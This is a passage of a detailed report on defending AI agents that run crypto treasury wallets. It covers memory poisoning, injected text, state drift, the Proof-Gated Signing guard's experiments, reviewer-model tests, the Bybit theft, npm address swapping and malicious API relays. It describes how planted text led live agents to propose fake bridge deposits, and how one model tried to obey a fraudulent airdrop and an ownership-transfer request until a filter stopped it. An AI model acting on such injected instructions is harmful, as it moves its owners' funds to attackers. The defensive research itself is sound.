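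For a company with a few dozen suppliers, these blocked payments should be rare enough for a person to handle. An agent that buys from new sellers all day would need the small-payment cap, and its owner would have to accept some losses.

### Wrong addresses with trusted labels

A provenance label records where a value came from, so it can't catch a wrong value from an approved source. If an employee copies a thief's address from a forged supplier email into the registry, every later payment to that supplier will pass the policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that authenticated data shouldn't automatically be trusted, because authentication establishes who sent the data, not whether it is correct. The Optimism Foundation had a similar problem, since the unusable address came from Wintermute itself.

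An agent may label false information as trusted because it comes from the agent's own memory. Attackers got their address saved in ElizaOS's history, and a system that trusts all of its own memory would accept that address. The position paper describes a real case in which a malicious document or website could plant instructions in the memory of ChatGPT's macOS app, which would then keep sending the user's later conversations to the attacker's server.

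To prevent this, the software has to save the original label with each memory. A note based on an email should still be untrusted months later, however many times the agent has rewritten it. *Agent-Sentry* also counts how many untrusted retrievals in a row fed into a value, and treats two or more as a sign of laundering. That count is useful only if the software keeps the record of those retrievals each time the agent saves and reloads the note. A treasury could also refuse to take addresses from memory at all.

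A compromised tool is harder to defend against. Kolluri and colleagues assume tools are trustworthy, and their guarantees don't cover poisoned ones. If an intruder controls the service that looks up suppliers, it can return the intruder's address, and the interpreter will label that address as coming from the registry. A wallet that checks recipients against its own allowlist could still refuse the payment, provided the intruder can't also change that list.

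## Simulation, review by a second model, and conditions enforced on-chain

An address can come from an approved source and still belong to a contract that takes the wallet's money. To see what a contract will do, software can simulate the transaction before sending it. The simulation runs the transaction on a copy of the chain's current state, as if the wallet had sent it, and records what changes.

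Simulation is useful because a contract's author can give a function any name. Suppose a web page offers the treasury agent free tokens, and the agent proposes two calls, one granting the page's contract an unlimited USDC allowance and the other running a function called "claim". Decoding the calldata shows an approval and a claim, which could pass for a routine airdrop, but simulating the calls shows the wallet's entire USDC balance going to a stranger.

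Simulation also exposes a fake trading pool that quotes a fair price but pays out only 1% of the quoted amount. The quote and the calldata look right, but the wallet's balance barely rises in the simulation.

However, the result describes the chain only at the time of the check. Other people can change the chain's state before the transaction executes, a problem called state drift.

### What can change after the check

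Suppose the agent wants to swap 40,000 USDT for USDC through an upgradeable pool. The simulation shows the wallet receiving almost 40,000 USDC, so the guard software approves the swap and the wallet signs it. Before the network executes the swap, the pool's administrator switches the contract to new code that takes the USDT and returns nothing. Neither the transaction nor the pool's address has changed since the check.

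A token's fee can change in the same way. Some tokens deduct a fee from every transfer and send it to an address that the token's owner picks. Suppose the fee is zero when the software simulates a payment of 10,000 tokens, and the owner raises it to 60% before the payment executes. The supplier gets 4,000 tokens and the fee address gets 6,000. The paying wallet still loses 10,000 tokens, as the simulation predicted, so software that checks only the wallet's balance would not detect the change.

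Prices also change, sometimes because someone manipulates them. In a sandwich attack, a trader sees a pending swap, buys the same token first to raise its price, lets the swap execute at the worse price, and then sells.

Running the simulation again just before signing would shorten the gap but not close it, because the attacker can wait until the transaction is pending. To close it, something has to check the result when the transaction executes.

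### How Proof-Gated Signing works

*Proof-Gated Signing*, a preprint by the independent researcher Bravish Ghosh, describes a guard that does this. The guard sits between the agent and the signing key, simulates each proposed batch of calls, and tests the effects against the owner's policy. It then sets limits at or close to the simulated result and proves that any result within them satisfies the policy. The wallet is a smart contract that enforces those limits as post-conditions and cancels the whole batch if any fails.

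In the threat model, the attacker can put anything into the text the agent reads, so the agent may propose any batch. The attacker can also trade ahead of a pending transaction, upgrade contracts, change the fees of tokens they own and read the post-conditions before the transaction executes. The system can be trusted only if the guard's code is correct, the agent cannot sign without the guard, the wallet contract works and the main token contracts report balances truthfully. True prices must also lie within a stated range, and the policy must reflect what the owner wants.

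The policy has a value rule and four structural rules. For the value rule, let Δₐ be the change in the wallet's balance of asset *a*, *p*ₐ the price of that asset, and πₐ the amount credited as payments to approved payees. The unexplained loss *L* and the outflow *V* are

*L* = −Σ Δₐ*p*ₐ − Σ πₐ*p*ₐ

*V* = Σ (max(−Δₐ, 0) − πₐ)*p*ₐ

So *L* is the value that left the wallet minus the value that came in and the approved payments. *V* counts only what left, again without the approved payments. A batch passes if

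*L* ≤ *sV* + *f* and *W*(spent) + *L* ≤ *W*(max)

In the experiments, *s* was 3%, *f* was $25 and *W*(max), the budget for a whole session, was $5,000. Both conditions must hold for every price within 0.5% of the stated one. The allowance for losses covers the fees and price impact of honest trades.

The structural rules are simpler:

- Money may go to ordinary accounts only if they belong to approved payees, and only up to each payee's cap.
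- No untrusted spender may have an allowance left when the batch ends.
- Contracts that the wallet owns must keep their owner.
- Tokens without a price in the guard's table may not enter or leave the wallet.

As written, the first structural rule covers only ordinary accounts, so a thief who collected the money at a contract would be subject only to the value rule. That rule lets through about $25 in a standalone payment and could let through more than $1,000 hidden in a $100,000 swap.

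### One swap under the loss rule

Suppose the wallet sells 10,000 USDC for wrapped ether (WETH), at stated prices of $1 and $2,500. The simulation shows it receiving 3.95 WETH. The guard first tests that result at the least favourable prices in the range, with USDC at $1.005 and WETH at $2,487.50. It then tests whether the wallet could accept 1% less WETH, which leaves room for ordinary price movements.

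| Case | Unexplained loss | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.95 WETH at the stated prices | $125.00 | $325.00 | Pass |
| 3.95 WETH at the least favourable prices | $224.38 | $326.50 | Pass |
| 3.9105 WETH (1% less) at the least favourable prices | $322.63 | $326.50 | Pass, narrowly |

The guard can therefore sign the swap with the two main conditions that at most 10,000 USDC leaves the wallet and at least 3.9105 WETH arrives. If a sandwich attack would reduce the amount received to 3.8 WETH, the wallet cancels the swap.

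With a simulated result of 3.94 WETH, the 1% tolerance would bring the possible loss to $347.26, which is over the limit, so the guard would drop the tolerance and require the full 3.94 WETH. The fake pool that pays out 1% would return 0.04 WETH, a loss of $9,900 at the stated prices, and the guard would reject the trade before signing anything.

### From simulation to post-conditions

For each batch, the guard follows these steps:

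1. It takes a snapshot of a local copy of the chain, runs the batch there, reads the effects and restores the snapshot.
2. It refuses the batch if the trial run fails or breaks a structural rule.
3. It searches for prices within the range at which the simulated result would break the value rule. If there are any, it refuses and gives them to the agent as the reason.
4. It sets a limit for each asset. Outflows may not exceed the simulated amounts, inflows must reach 99% of them, and balances that the batch didn't touch may not fall.
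5. It searches again, this time over every price in the range and every result that meets those limits. If some combination would break the value rule, it removes the 1% tolerance and repeats the search, and refuses if that fails too.
6. It adds the amounts that payees must receive, caps on the remaining allowances and checks on ownership, then signs a single call that makes the wallet run the batch and test everything.

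Steps 3 and 5 search using an SMT solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of conditions or proves that none exist. Ghosh says the present policy doesn't strictly need one, since the worst case always lies at an extreme of the price range, as in the table above. He uses a solver because it produces a concrete example for each refusal, and because the same code would work for more complicated policies, such as a minimum total holding of stablecoins.

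A swap's ordinary minimum output is also a post-condition, but a much narrower one. It protects only one token in one swap, so it would not stop a second transfer hidden in the same batch. The minimum is also set by the agent, which may have been misled. In several of the test scenarios, the agent set it to zero.

The guard counts a direct transfer to an approved payee as a payment, not a loss. The first draft credited the amount written in the calldata. An independent audit found that a token with a transfer fee could then send part of that amount to the token's owner without the guard counting it as a loss. The guard now credits the smaller of the intended amount and the amount the payee received in the simulation. The wallet also checks at execution that the payee has received at least that much.

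### What the theorem covers

The theorem applies when the solver has proved that every result within the limits satisfies the value rule, and the wallet finishes the batch without cancelling it. Under these conditions, the actual result satisfies the value rule at every price in the range, each credited payee has received at least the credited amount, each allowance the guard capped is at or below its cap, and each contract the guard checked still has the same owner.

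This holds whatever happened on the chain after the simulation. The wallet records the balances, runs the calls and tests the results within one transaction, and no other transaction can run partway through it. A result outside the limits cancels the whole transaction, so the solver has already covered any result that remains.

The theorem doesn't cover assets that the guard doesn't track, such as NFTs, or signed messages such as permits, which never pass through the guard as transactions. It also excludes effects that the guard checks only in the simulation, such as ether that a contract forwards to an ordinary account during the batch. The guard can also miss an allowance if no approval appeared in the simulation and nobody granted one earlier in the session.

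A different kind of gap is that the policy permits small losses. A dishonest pool that costs the wallet just under 2% on every swap can satisfy the value rule each time. Only the session budget stops it, and that budget resets each session.

An attacker who keeps moving the price can also make the wallet cancel swap after swap. The owner loses time and still pays network fees for each attempt.

### Results on 260 scenarios

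Ghosh built a local test chain with three ordinary tokens, a token whose fee the attacker could change as its owner, five legitimate pools, a treasury vault and several malicious contracts. The wallet held about $1.85 million. He wrote ten variants each of 14 kinds of attack and 12 kinds of legitimate activity, for 140 harmful and 120 benign scenarios. A scenario counted as harmful if, without a defence, more than $1 reached the attacker or an address nobody can spend from, or the vault changed owner. This definition didn't depend on the policy, so the guard wasn't scored against its own rules.

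| Defence | Harmful scenarios prevented | Benign scenarios passed | Total lost in the harmful scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | $12.18 million |
| Static allowlist | 71.4% | 83.3% | $558,000 |
| Simulation and policy check only | 57.9% | 97.5% | $855,000 |
| Full system without the payee check | 86.4% | 97.5% | $80,000 |
| Full system | 93.6% | 97.5% | $42,000 |

The allowlist stopped more attacks than simulation did, though it also blocked more honest activity. The breakdown by attack explains why:

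| Attack | Scenarios | Stopped by allowlist | Stopped by simulation only | Stopped by full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to the attacker, to a look-alike address, or hidden in a normal swap | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Unlimited allowance that the attacker uses at once or later | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Fake pool or fake bridge | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Transfer of the vault's ownership | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
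| Pool upgraded after the check | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Token fee raised before a sale | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Token fee raised before a payment | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Sandwich of a swap with no minimum output | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Sandwich by a trader who reads the post-conditions | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Slow drain through many small losses | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

Simulation alone failed in all 50 scenarios where something changed after the check. The allowlist stopped the upgraded-pool and slow-drain attacks only because the owner had not approved either pool.

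All three defences stopped all 30 scenarios involving a plain payment to the wrong address, because each had a list of approved payees. The post-conditions made no difference in these scenarios, but they matter when the address is right and the result changes.

The wallet cancelled 40 of the 50 drift attacks. In the other ten, the trader could see how much room the post-conditions left but found no way to profit within it, so the swaps went through normally. Without a guard, the same trader took between $13,300 and $32,300 each time. The trader might have profited despite the guard if the tolerance had been wider than 1% or the pool had charged less than its 0.3% fee, which the trader had to pay twice.

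When the token's owner raised the fee before a payment, the payee received only 10% to 70% of the money, but the wallet's balance changed exactly as simulated. All ten of these attacks succeeded without the payee check.

The slow drain accounts for all nine failures. Each swap lost about 1.8%, and the session budget stopped the attacker after $4,530 to $4,760. With no defence, the attacker made between $5,700 and $10,800.

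### What it costs honest users

The full system blocked three of the 120 benign scenarios. All three were large swaps that would actually have cost 2.2% to 2.6%, which is under the 3% limit, but would have exceeded the limit at the least favourable prices in the range. The allowlist blocked 20, including every swap through a legitimate pool that wasn't on it.

In longer sessions, the guard blocks some honest transactions because ordinary fees use up the loss budget. In five sessions of 40 honest transactions each, the guard allowed 183 of the 200. The budget blocked nine, starting after 23 to 31 transactions. When Ghosh let the pools' prices move away from the guard's fixed prices, the guard allowed only 155. An owner would therefore need fresh price data and a budget that grows with the amount traded.

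The checks add about 41,000 gas (the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation) to a typical transaction that used 90,000. At 10 gwei (billionths of an ether) per unit of gas and $2,500 per ether, this would cost about $1. The median check took 163 milliseconds and the slowest about half a second, although a remote server would be slower. Neither the fee nor the delay is a serious objection for a 40,000 USDC payment.

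### Asking a second model

Many developers would rather have another model review the transaction. Ghosh tested this on a subset of 120 scenarios, half of them harmful. The reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, received the user's task and the decoded calls, with labels on the addresses that a wallet would recognise, and returned "allow" or "deny". In a second version of the test, it also received the simulated effects.

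It prevented 58.3% of the attacks in both versions, compared with 93.3% for the full guard on the same scenarios. But it didn't stop the same attacks each time. The table gives the number handled correctly out of five:

| Scenario | Model alone | Model with simulation | Full guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice paid to the attacker | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Payment to a look-alike address | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Fake pool | 1 | 5 | 5 |
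| Fake bridge | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Sandwich of a swap with no minimum output | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Pool upgraded after the check | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Token fee raised before a sale | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Slow drain | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Honest swap with no minimum output | 0 | 4 | 5 |

Seeing the simulation helped the model catch four more fake pools. But it also led the model to approve all five upgrade attacks, up from two, and to miss one sandwich attack, so the total number of attacks caught didn't change. The upgrade attacks looked clean in simulation because the administrator hadn't yet replaced the code, and the model apparently treated the clean result as evidence of safety.

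With or without the simulation, the model allowed every fake-bridge deposit, which makes the same calls as a real one. It also allowed two of the five payments directly to the attacker and two of the five to look-alike addresses. A list of approved payees would have stopped every payment of both kinds. Five scenarios of each kind are too few to give precise rates, but this is a poor result for a treasury that pays invoices.

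The model's one advantage was that it could recognise a risk before any harm appeared. It refused all five swaps that had no minimum output and were about to be hit by a sandwich attack, while simulation alone passed all five. It also refused five harmless swaps that had no minimum output, which is reasonable caution. A second model therefore seems useful as an extra reviewer that can refuse transactions, provided its approval never replaces a fixed check.

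### Twenty episodes with live agents

In the scripted scenarios, the agent has already been fooled. Ghosh also let Claude Opus 5.5 and a Claude Haiku model operate the wallet on ten tasks each, six of which contained planted text. As described earlier, both models proposed the fake-bridge deposit and ignored the spoofed invoice. They also ignored an advertisement for a fake pool.

Opus and Haiku differed on the other three attacks. When a quoting tool's output asked for an extra fee, Opus made the swap without paying it and Haiku abandoned the task. Opus also declined a fraudulent airdrop and a request to transfer the vault's ownership. Haiku reported that it had tried to comply with both, but a safety filter in the software running the agent blocked the calls. A test that counted only completed proposals would have made Haiku look safer than it was.

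The guard and the allowlist each rejected both fake-bridge deposits. The guard also rejected two malformed proposals from Haiku, which would have failed on the blockchain anyway.

Twenty episodes are too few to estimate an error rate. Ghosh had also told the agents, truthfully, that they were on a test network, which may have affected how careful they were. Still, the pattern agrees with the reviewer's results. The models missed the fake bridge both as agents and as reviewers, because nothing in the request itself was suspicious.

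### How far to trust the results

Ghosh designed both the defence and the attacks, so the 93.6% describes how the guard handles these 14 kinds of attack. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 88% to 97%, but that covers only chance variation among scenarios like these. If Ghosh had written more slow drains, the score would have been lower. He says that the figure doesn't estimate real-world effectiveness and that the results for each kind of attack are more informative.

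The test contracts are also simplified. The pools use a basic pricing formula, the reference prices never change, and the attackers follow scripts. Ghosh didn't replay any real thefts. He also didn't measure how often real transactions come out differently from their simulations, so it isn't clear how much money state drift costs in practice. He calls this measurement the most valuable next step. All the models came from Anthropic, and a reviewer model from another developer might make different mistakes.

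Ghosh released the code and logs, and a second run reproduced all 1,300 results. This shows that the software is consistent but doesn't independently confirm the findings. The audit is more reassuring. Besides the payment flaw, it found that a headline claim was incorrect and that no drift attack had been designed with the guard in mind. Ghosh corrected all of these problems.

*APort Vault* (2026) used a public contest with a $6,500 prize pool to collect attacks on a banking agent. Contestants tried to make the agent send money where the policy forbade it. The researchers replayed the 4,371 attempts on 14 models from eight developers, with and without a fixed check between the model and the payment tool. The check implemented their own specification, so they weren't neutral either, but they hadn't written the attacks. A similar contest for wallet guards would provide much better evidence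 than another test suite written by a guard's designer.

### The invoice and the problem of real bridges

The guard blocks any large outflow that brings nothing back, which stops fake bridges but also genuine ones. When the treasury sends 40,000 USDC through Circle's bridge, the guard counts the whole amount as unexplained loss. At the stated price the limit is 0.03 × 40,000 + 25, or $1,225, so the guard blocks the payment.

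Ghosh accepts that genuine bridges need an explicit rule authorising the outflow, much like the list of approved payees. Once the owner adds such a rule, protection from fake bridges depends on whether the right contracts are listed, as it does with a registry. The experiments therefore don't show that the guard can tell a real bridge from a fake one.

A post-condition on Ethereum also can't test whether the supplier has received the money on Base, because the Ethereum wallet can't read the other chain. The post-condition can limit how much USDC leaves the wallet and confirm that the bridge has no allowance left, but the software still has to compare the recipient in the calldata with the registry before signing.

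If the supplier accepted payment on Ethereum, the guard would suit this payment much better. The transfer would count as an approved payment, the unexplained loss would be zero, and the wallet would cancel the transaction unless the supplier's balance rose by the full 40,000 USDC. The owner would only have to set a cap for that supplier high enough to cover the payment, since the experiments used caps of $10,000 and $20,000.

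### ChainClaw and PACE

*ChainClaw* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader system built on the agent framework OpenClaw. The system simulates each action and scores its risk. An "action guard" then applies fixed rules, and a language model reconsiders doubtful cases by checking the address's history and whether the action fits the user's intent. If the action passes, the user sees a plain-language preview before signing. The reasoning component has no access to the private key. After sending a transaction, the system tracks it until it succeeds or fails.

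These safeguards work before signing or monitor what happens afterwards. They don't make the wallet cancel a transaction whose result has changed, so an upgrade between preview and execution could still cause a loss.

The tests were much narrower than Ghosh's. The seven tasks included two balance or allowance queries, a transfer of 10 USDC to an address given in the task, and an instruction to drain the wallet. ChainClaw got full marks on all seven. On the draining task, plain OpenClaw scored zero for safety, as did ChainClaw without its action guard. ChainClaw scored 0.60 with only the fixed rules and 0.65 without simulation, so the fixed rules, the model's review and the simulation all seem to have contributed.

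Wei and colleagues tested every system with a single model, moonshot-v1-8k. The gains may differ with other models, since Yin found that the same safety layer helped one model by 77 points and another by 3. The tasks that would have changed the blockchain stopped at the preview, so state drift couldn't occur. The transfer task supplied the address, so the test provides little evidence about choosing a recipient.

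Twelve people also tried ChainClaw and a system resembling OpenClaw in three scenarios. They rated safety on a seven-point scale, giving ChainClaw 6.31 and the other system 4.18. These ratings measure how safe people felt, not whether they would have noticed a wrong address in the preview.

PACE, another system for blockchain trading, puts more of the enforcement in the wallet. As Kumar and colleagues describe it, PACE issues a signed policy decision that ties the approved intent and the simulation report to the exact bytes of the transaction, and a smart-contract wallet enforces the authorisation. The signed decision resembles the Policy Decision Record that Alqithami proposed for auditing, but the wallet also enforces it. If someone replaced the supplier's address after the approval, the bytes would no longer match and the wallet should refuse the transaction.

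Their description of PACE covers its design but gives no test results, so it is evidence of what the system is meant to enforce, not of how well it does so. Tying an approval to exact bytes also doesn't by itself prevent state drift. In the earlier examples of the upgraded pool and the raised fee, the bytes stayed the same but the outcome changed. A wallet that enforced such an approval would still need conditions on the result, such as the amount the supplier must receive.

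## Human approval and changes made after the choice

Some payments have to go to a person because fixed rules can't settle them. For example, a new supplier has no registry entry, and a very large sum may deserve a second look. The person can judge the payment only from the information shown on the screen.

Suppose the treasury agent asks its owner to approve "pay the invoice". The owner knows the invoice is due and agrees. But the same words describe a payment to the supplier and a payment to a thief who altered the invoice. "Bridge funds" tells the owner even less, because it names neither the bridge nor whoever gets the money on the other chain. For the 40,000 USDC invoice, the owner would need to see this:

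| Item | What the screen should show | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Name | The supplier's name and ID, from the registry | The agent may have picked another supplier |
| Full address | All 40 digits, and whether they match the registry exactly | A look-alike address could pass |
| Chain | Base, decoded from the bridge's number 6 | The money could arrive on Avalanche |
| Final recipient | The supplier's address inside the bridge call, as well as the bridge contract | A genuine bridge could pay a stranger |
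| Amount | 40,000 USDC leaving, and the least the supplier will receive after fees | A high fee could come out of the supplier's money |
| Allowance | TokenMessengerV2 may take exactly 40,000 USDC | An unlimited allowance could outlast the payment |
| Source of the address | The registry entry, who approved it and how they confirmed it | The address may have come from the invoice itself |
| New or known | How often the company has paid this entry, or a clear "first payment" | A changed address could look like routine |

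A screen that shortens an address to its first four and last four digits hides the other 32, where a look-alike would differ from the real address. Showing all 40 digits is better, but few people will read them carefully every time. Software should compare the address with the real one and show the result beside the full address.

The "known" label should come from the registry too. If it came from the wallet's transaction history, address poisoning could make an attacker's address look like one the wallet had used before. The model shouldn't write any of this text, because in the CrAIBench tests an agent could ask for confirmation with the attacker's address already filled in.

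### What Bybit's signers saw

Even a complete approval screen does not protect the person signing if it shows a different transaction from the one they sign. Thieves used such a mismatch on 21 February 2025 to take more than $1.4 billion, including 401,347 ether, from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, though no agent was involved. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) describes it as the largest cryptocurrency theft ever recorded.

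Bybit kept the ether in a Safe wallet that required signatures from at least three people. The signers prepared and approved transactions on Safe's website, and that day they were making a routine transfer to another Bybit wallet. The attackers had apparently taken over a Safe developer's computer and used it to add their own code to the website, according to findings by Sygnia, a security firm that investigated the theft, reported in The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*. Coinspeaker's *Safe{Wallet} Under Fire* reports that they added the code on 19 February and that it stayed inactive until Bybit's transfer two days later.

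Rivas and colleagues recovered the altered code and worked out what it did:

1. It checked whether the wallet and the signer belonged to Bybit. For everyone else, the website worked normally.
2. It saved a copy of the intended transfer, then put a different transaction in its place just before asking for a signature.
3. The signer approved the substitute.
4. The code put the original details back beside the new signature, so the next signer would also see an ordinary transfer.

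The last step is partly inferred from the code, but it fits what Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said in a livestream two hours after the theft. Zhou signed last, and CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* reports that he said the screen showed the correct address. All the signers relied on the same website, so requiring three signatures gave Bybit very little extra protection from a forged page.

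Even in its raw form, the substitute didn't look like a theft, because its calldata began with the same four bytes as a token payment and gave an amount of zero. But it was a delegatecall, which makes a wallet run another contract's code as if it were the wallet's own. The attackers' contract had a function called "transfer" that moved no tokens and instead wrote the address in the recipient field to the place where the wallet stores the address of its implementation. The wallet then ran the attackers' code, which allowed them to empty it.

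A hardware wallet is a separate device that holds the key and has its own screen. Some hardware wallets support EIP-712, the standard for the typed messages described earlier, and would have shown the signers the message's fields, though the inner call would still have appeared as hexadecimal digits. The most important visible difference was a 1 instead of a 0 in the "operation" field. Bybit had signed a similar delegatecall on 14 January to move another token, so a signer who noticed the 1 might have thought it was normal.

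### Tying the approval to the transaction

To prevent such a substitution, the approval has to apply to exact bytes. Let *T* be the complete transaction, including the chain, the wallet, the sequence number, the contract it calls, the type of call, any ether, the calldata and an expiry time. A hash function *H* turns *T* into a short fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find another transaction with the same one. The process would be:

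1. The agent's software builds *T* and sends it to a separate approval device or program.
2. That program decodes the recipient, amount and other fields from *T* itself. It ignores any description that came with the transaction.
3. The person reads the decoded fields and approves *H*(*T*).
4. Just before signing, the signer computes the hash of the bytes in front of it, *H*(*T*′). It signs only if *H*(*T*′) = *H*(*T*).

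If anyone changes even one digit of the supplier's address, adds a call or raises the allowance after step 3, the hashes will differ and the signer will not sign. The invoice payment needs an allowance and a bridge deposit, so *T* should contain both calls in that order. The network fee may have to change while the transaction waits, and the simplest solution is to include a maximum fee in *T*.

Step 2 has to run somewhere that the agent and the website can't alter. At Bybit, Safe's page supplied both the transaction details shown to the signers and the data they signed. If the page had also calculated the hash, the hash would have matched the attackers' transaction.

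Safe has since made its server check that a signature belongs to the transaction submitted with it, and Rivas and colleagues confirmed that it rejects mismatches. This should catch the fourth step of the attack, but it wouldn't protect the first signer, because whoever controls the page can still display a false transaction.

The checks also have to run before anyone releases a signature. Bybit's wallet accepted a correctly signed transaction from any sender, and the attackers submitted the signed transaction to the network themselves. A check that Bybit ran only when sending its own transactions would not have run on this one.

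Like the preview guarantee in Yin's wallet, matching hashes don't show that the approved address belongs to the supplier.

### Clear signing

Decoding the bytes is routine when the wallet recognises the contract, but a wallet may have to handle thousands of contracts. For an unrecognised contract, it may show only hexadecimal digits, and approving those is called blind signing. ERC-7730 is a standard format for describing a contract's functions to wallets. Ledger, a hardware wallet maker, started it, and a working group of wallet developers, security firms and the Ethereum Foundation launched it publicly on 12 May 2026, as announced in *Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026).

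A descriptor is a file that lists a contract's address on each chain and gives a readable label and format for each argument of its functions. The wallet finds the descriptor that matches the transaction and fills in the values from the calldata. Because the descriptor is separate from the contract, people can write one even for a contract that nobody can change.

Ethereum.org's tutorial, *Add clear signing to your protocol with ERC-7730*, uses a token swap as its example. The wallet can show a list of fields or a single sentence, "Swap 1,000 USDC for at least 0.42 WETH". The sentence is much better than hexadecimal, but it leaves out who receives the WETH. The descriptor has a separate field for the recipient, so a wallet that displays every field will show it. A treasury should insist on the full list, because on a small screen that displays only the sentence, a swap that pays a stranger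 looks the same as one that pays the intended recipient.

To be useful for the invoice, a descriptor of Circle's bridge would have to show the number 6 as "Base" and the 32-byte recipient as an ordinary address. The owner still couldn't tell from it whether that address is the supplier's.

A descriptor can also be wrong. Anyone can submit one to the registry hosted by the Ethereum Foundation. Maintainers screen submissions, but according to the tutorial, inclusion doesn't imply an audit. Under a second standard, ERC-8176, independent reviewers can publish signed statements that a descriptor is accurate, and each wallet decides which reviewers to trust. A proposal in the forum thread *EIP-7730* would let a prepared transaction carry its own description for offline wallets. But whoever wrote the transaction may also have written the description, so a wallet would need a trusted reviewer's statement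 before relying on it.

Clear signing would have helped Bybit only if the signers' devices had decoded the call inside Safe's message and refused to sign when they found no descriptor for the attackers' contract. If the devices had fallen back to showing hexadecimal, the signers would have been no better off. Clear signing also remains awkward for wallets that are themselves contracts, which agents often use. In the same *EIP-7730* discussion, a contributor complains that the standard supports some of these wallets' features but seems to put them outside the scope of clear signing.

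Adoption is voluntary and hard to measure. WalletConnect, which links wallets to applications, describes the standard as live and lists Ledger, Trezor, MetaMask and Fireblocks among the companies involved. But a company can belong to the working group without showing its customers clear descriptions, and there seems to be no public count of wallets that show them. The format is still changing. Ledger's *ERC-7730 quick reference* covers version 1 and calls version 2 a draft, while the tutorial already tells developers to submit version 2 files.

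Sourcify contributes to the ERC-7730 standard, and its *Introduction to ERC-7730* acknowledges that extending the standard to millions of contracts and dozens of wallets won't be easy. *ERC-8283*, which proposes an on-chain registry, warns that the registry could become a whitelist with a bottleneck if wallets begin to block every contract without a descriptor. Like any whitelist, it would restrict agents that trade new tokens the most. For now, an owner should test the exact wallet and contracts the agent will use.

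### The npm packages that swapped addresses

The Bybit attackers altered one company's website, but in September 2025 other attackers found a way to reach many websites at once. Developers build web applications largely from free code packages that they download from a service called npm. According to the United Nations University (UNU), the attackers sent package maintainer Josh Junon a phishing email that seemed to come from npm. *Billion-Download npm Packages Hijacked in Crypto-Stealing Attack* (Underhill, 2025) reports that they then published malicious versions of 18 packages, which together had 2 billion downloads a week.

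The added code ran in the visitor's browser and replaced wallet addresses in the data a page received with the attackers' own. According to BeyondMachines, it chose the attackers' address with the smallest Levenshtein distance from the real one, meaning the fewest single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. Blockaid's *Attack Report* describes the replacements as nearly identical to the real addresses. That seems too strong, since the attackers had to write their addresses into the code before they knew whose payments they would intercept. Still, a rough likeness might fool someone who only glances at the first and last characters.

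The code could also alter a transaction just before signing. The security company Koi says the code changed recipients, spending permissions and swap targets, while the page could still look correct.

The malicious versions were available for only two or three hours. The 2 billion downloads are the packages' normal weekly total, not a count of victims. Blockaid points out that a project could also be exposed without choosing any of these packages, if another package it used depended on them.

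An agent running on a server wouldn't have triggered this code, which worked only in browsers. But its owner probably approves payments on a web page, so the agent could have chosen the supplier's address correctly and the code could still have replaced it in the owner's browser. An approval device that decodes the final bytes and compares them with the registry would have caught the change.

### Relays between the agent and its model

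An address can also change before the agent's software receives it. Many developers use a relay, a service that forwards requests to various models and returns the answers. (Researchers usually call these services API routers, but they are unrelated to the contracts that carry out swaps.) A relay decrypts each message before passing it on, so its operator can read and change everything. Even if the model writes the supplier's address correctly in a tool call, a dishonest operator can replace it, and the agent will receive a well-formed request to pay someone else.

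Asking the model whether it meant that address wouldn't help, because the question and the answer pass through the same relay. Asking a second model through that relay has the same weakness.

*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) tested 428 relays, including 28 paid ones from online marketplaces and 400 free ones from public communities. The researchers ran an isolated coding agent through each relay and carried out every tool call that came back. They also planted passwords and keys to see whether anyone would use them.

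| What happened | Paid relays (28) | Free relays (400) |
|---|---|---|
| The relay put malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| The relay did so only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Someone used a planted Amazon cloud credential | 0 | 17 |
| Someone emptied a planted Ethereum wallet | 0 | 1 |

Nine relays in 428 is about 2%, but *The Cost of Proxies* (2026) points out that the sample came from the grey market, where trouble was most likely, so this isn't the rate for relays in general. The true number in the sample may also be higher than nine, because a short test could miss relays that act only under certain conditions. One relay waited for 50 requests before it injected anything, and another acted only when the agent was running without human approval on certain kinds of project.

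The injected code changed commands and software packages, but as far as the study shows, none of these relays replaced a payment address. In the wallet theft, someone used a private key that had passed through the relay in readable form, which is a reason to keep private keys out of anything the model sees. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026) reports that the wallet held less than $50. It is hard to be sure which relay was responsible, because one relay often forwards traffic to another. Chaofan Shou, one of the researchers, posted on X that a relay had drained a client's $500,000 wallet, a separate loss from the one in the experiment. Frances reproduces the post in a Coinspeaker article, but the article gives no evidence for the claim.

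A later study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), found much less tampering. It tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 and confirmed no injected code in 3,332 responses. Four relays returned tool calls when the request had told the model not to make any, but none did so when the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. The two studies' results are compatible, because most relays in the later study had English websites and took cards or PayPal, and the requests were harmless and contained no keys to steal. The stray tool calls are a reason for a treasury's own software to reject any call it hasn't permitted, whatever the request told the model.

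Liu and colleagues also tested an agent-side filter that blocked downloads from unlisted sites and packages. In artificial tests, it stopped every ordinary injection and wrongly blocked 1% of normal commands. Attackers who knew about the filter could get past it every time, for instance by putting the malicious file on a permitted site. A payment check is harder to evade this way because the whole address must match one in the registry.

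The simplest protection is to connect to the model provider directly. If the company needs a relay, the model should return only the supplier's ID and leave the registry lookup to the company's software. A dishonest relay could then change the amount or choose another registered supplier, but couldn't introduce an address of its own. Liu and colleagues want model providers to sign their answers so that an agent can detect any change, but found no major provider that did so. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes running relays inside isolated hardware that clients can verify, which should keep the operator from reading or rewriting the messages. Neither signing nor isolated hardware would catch a wrong address chosen by the model.

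### How carefully people approve

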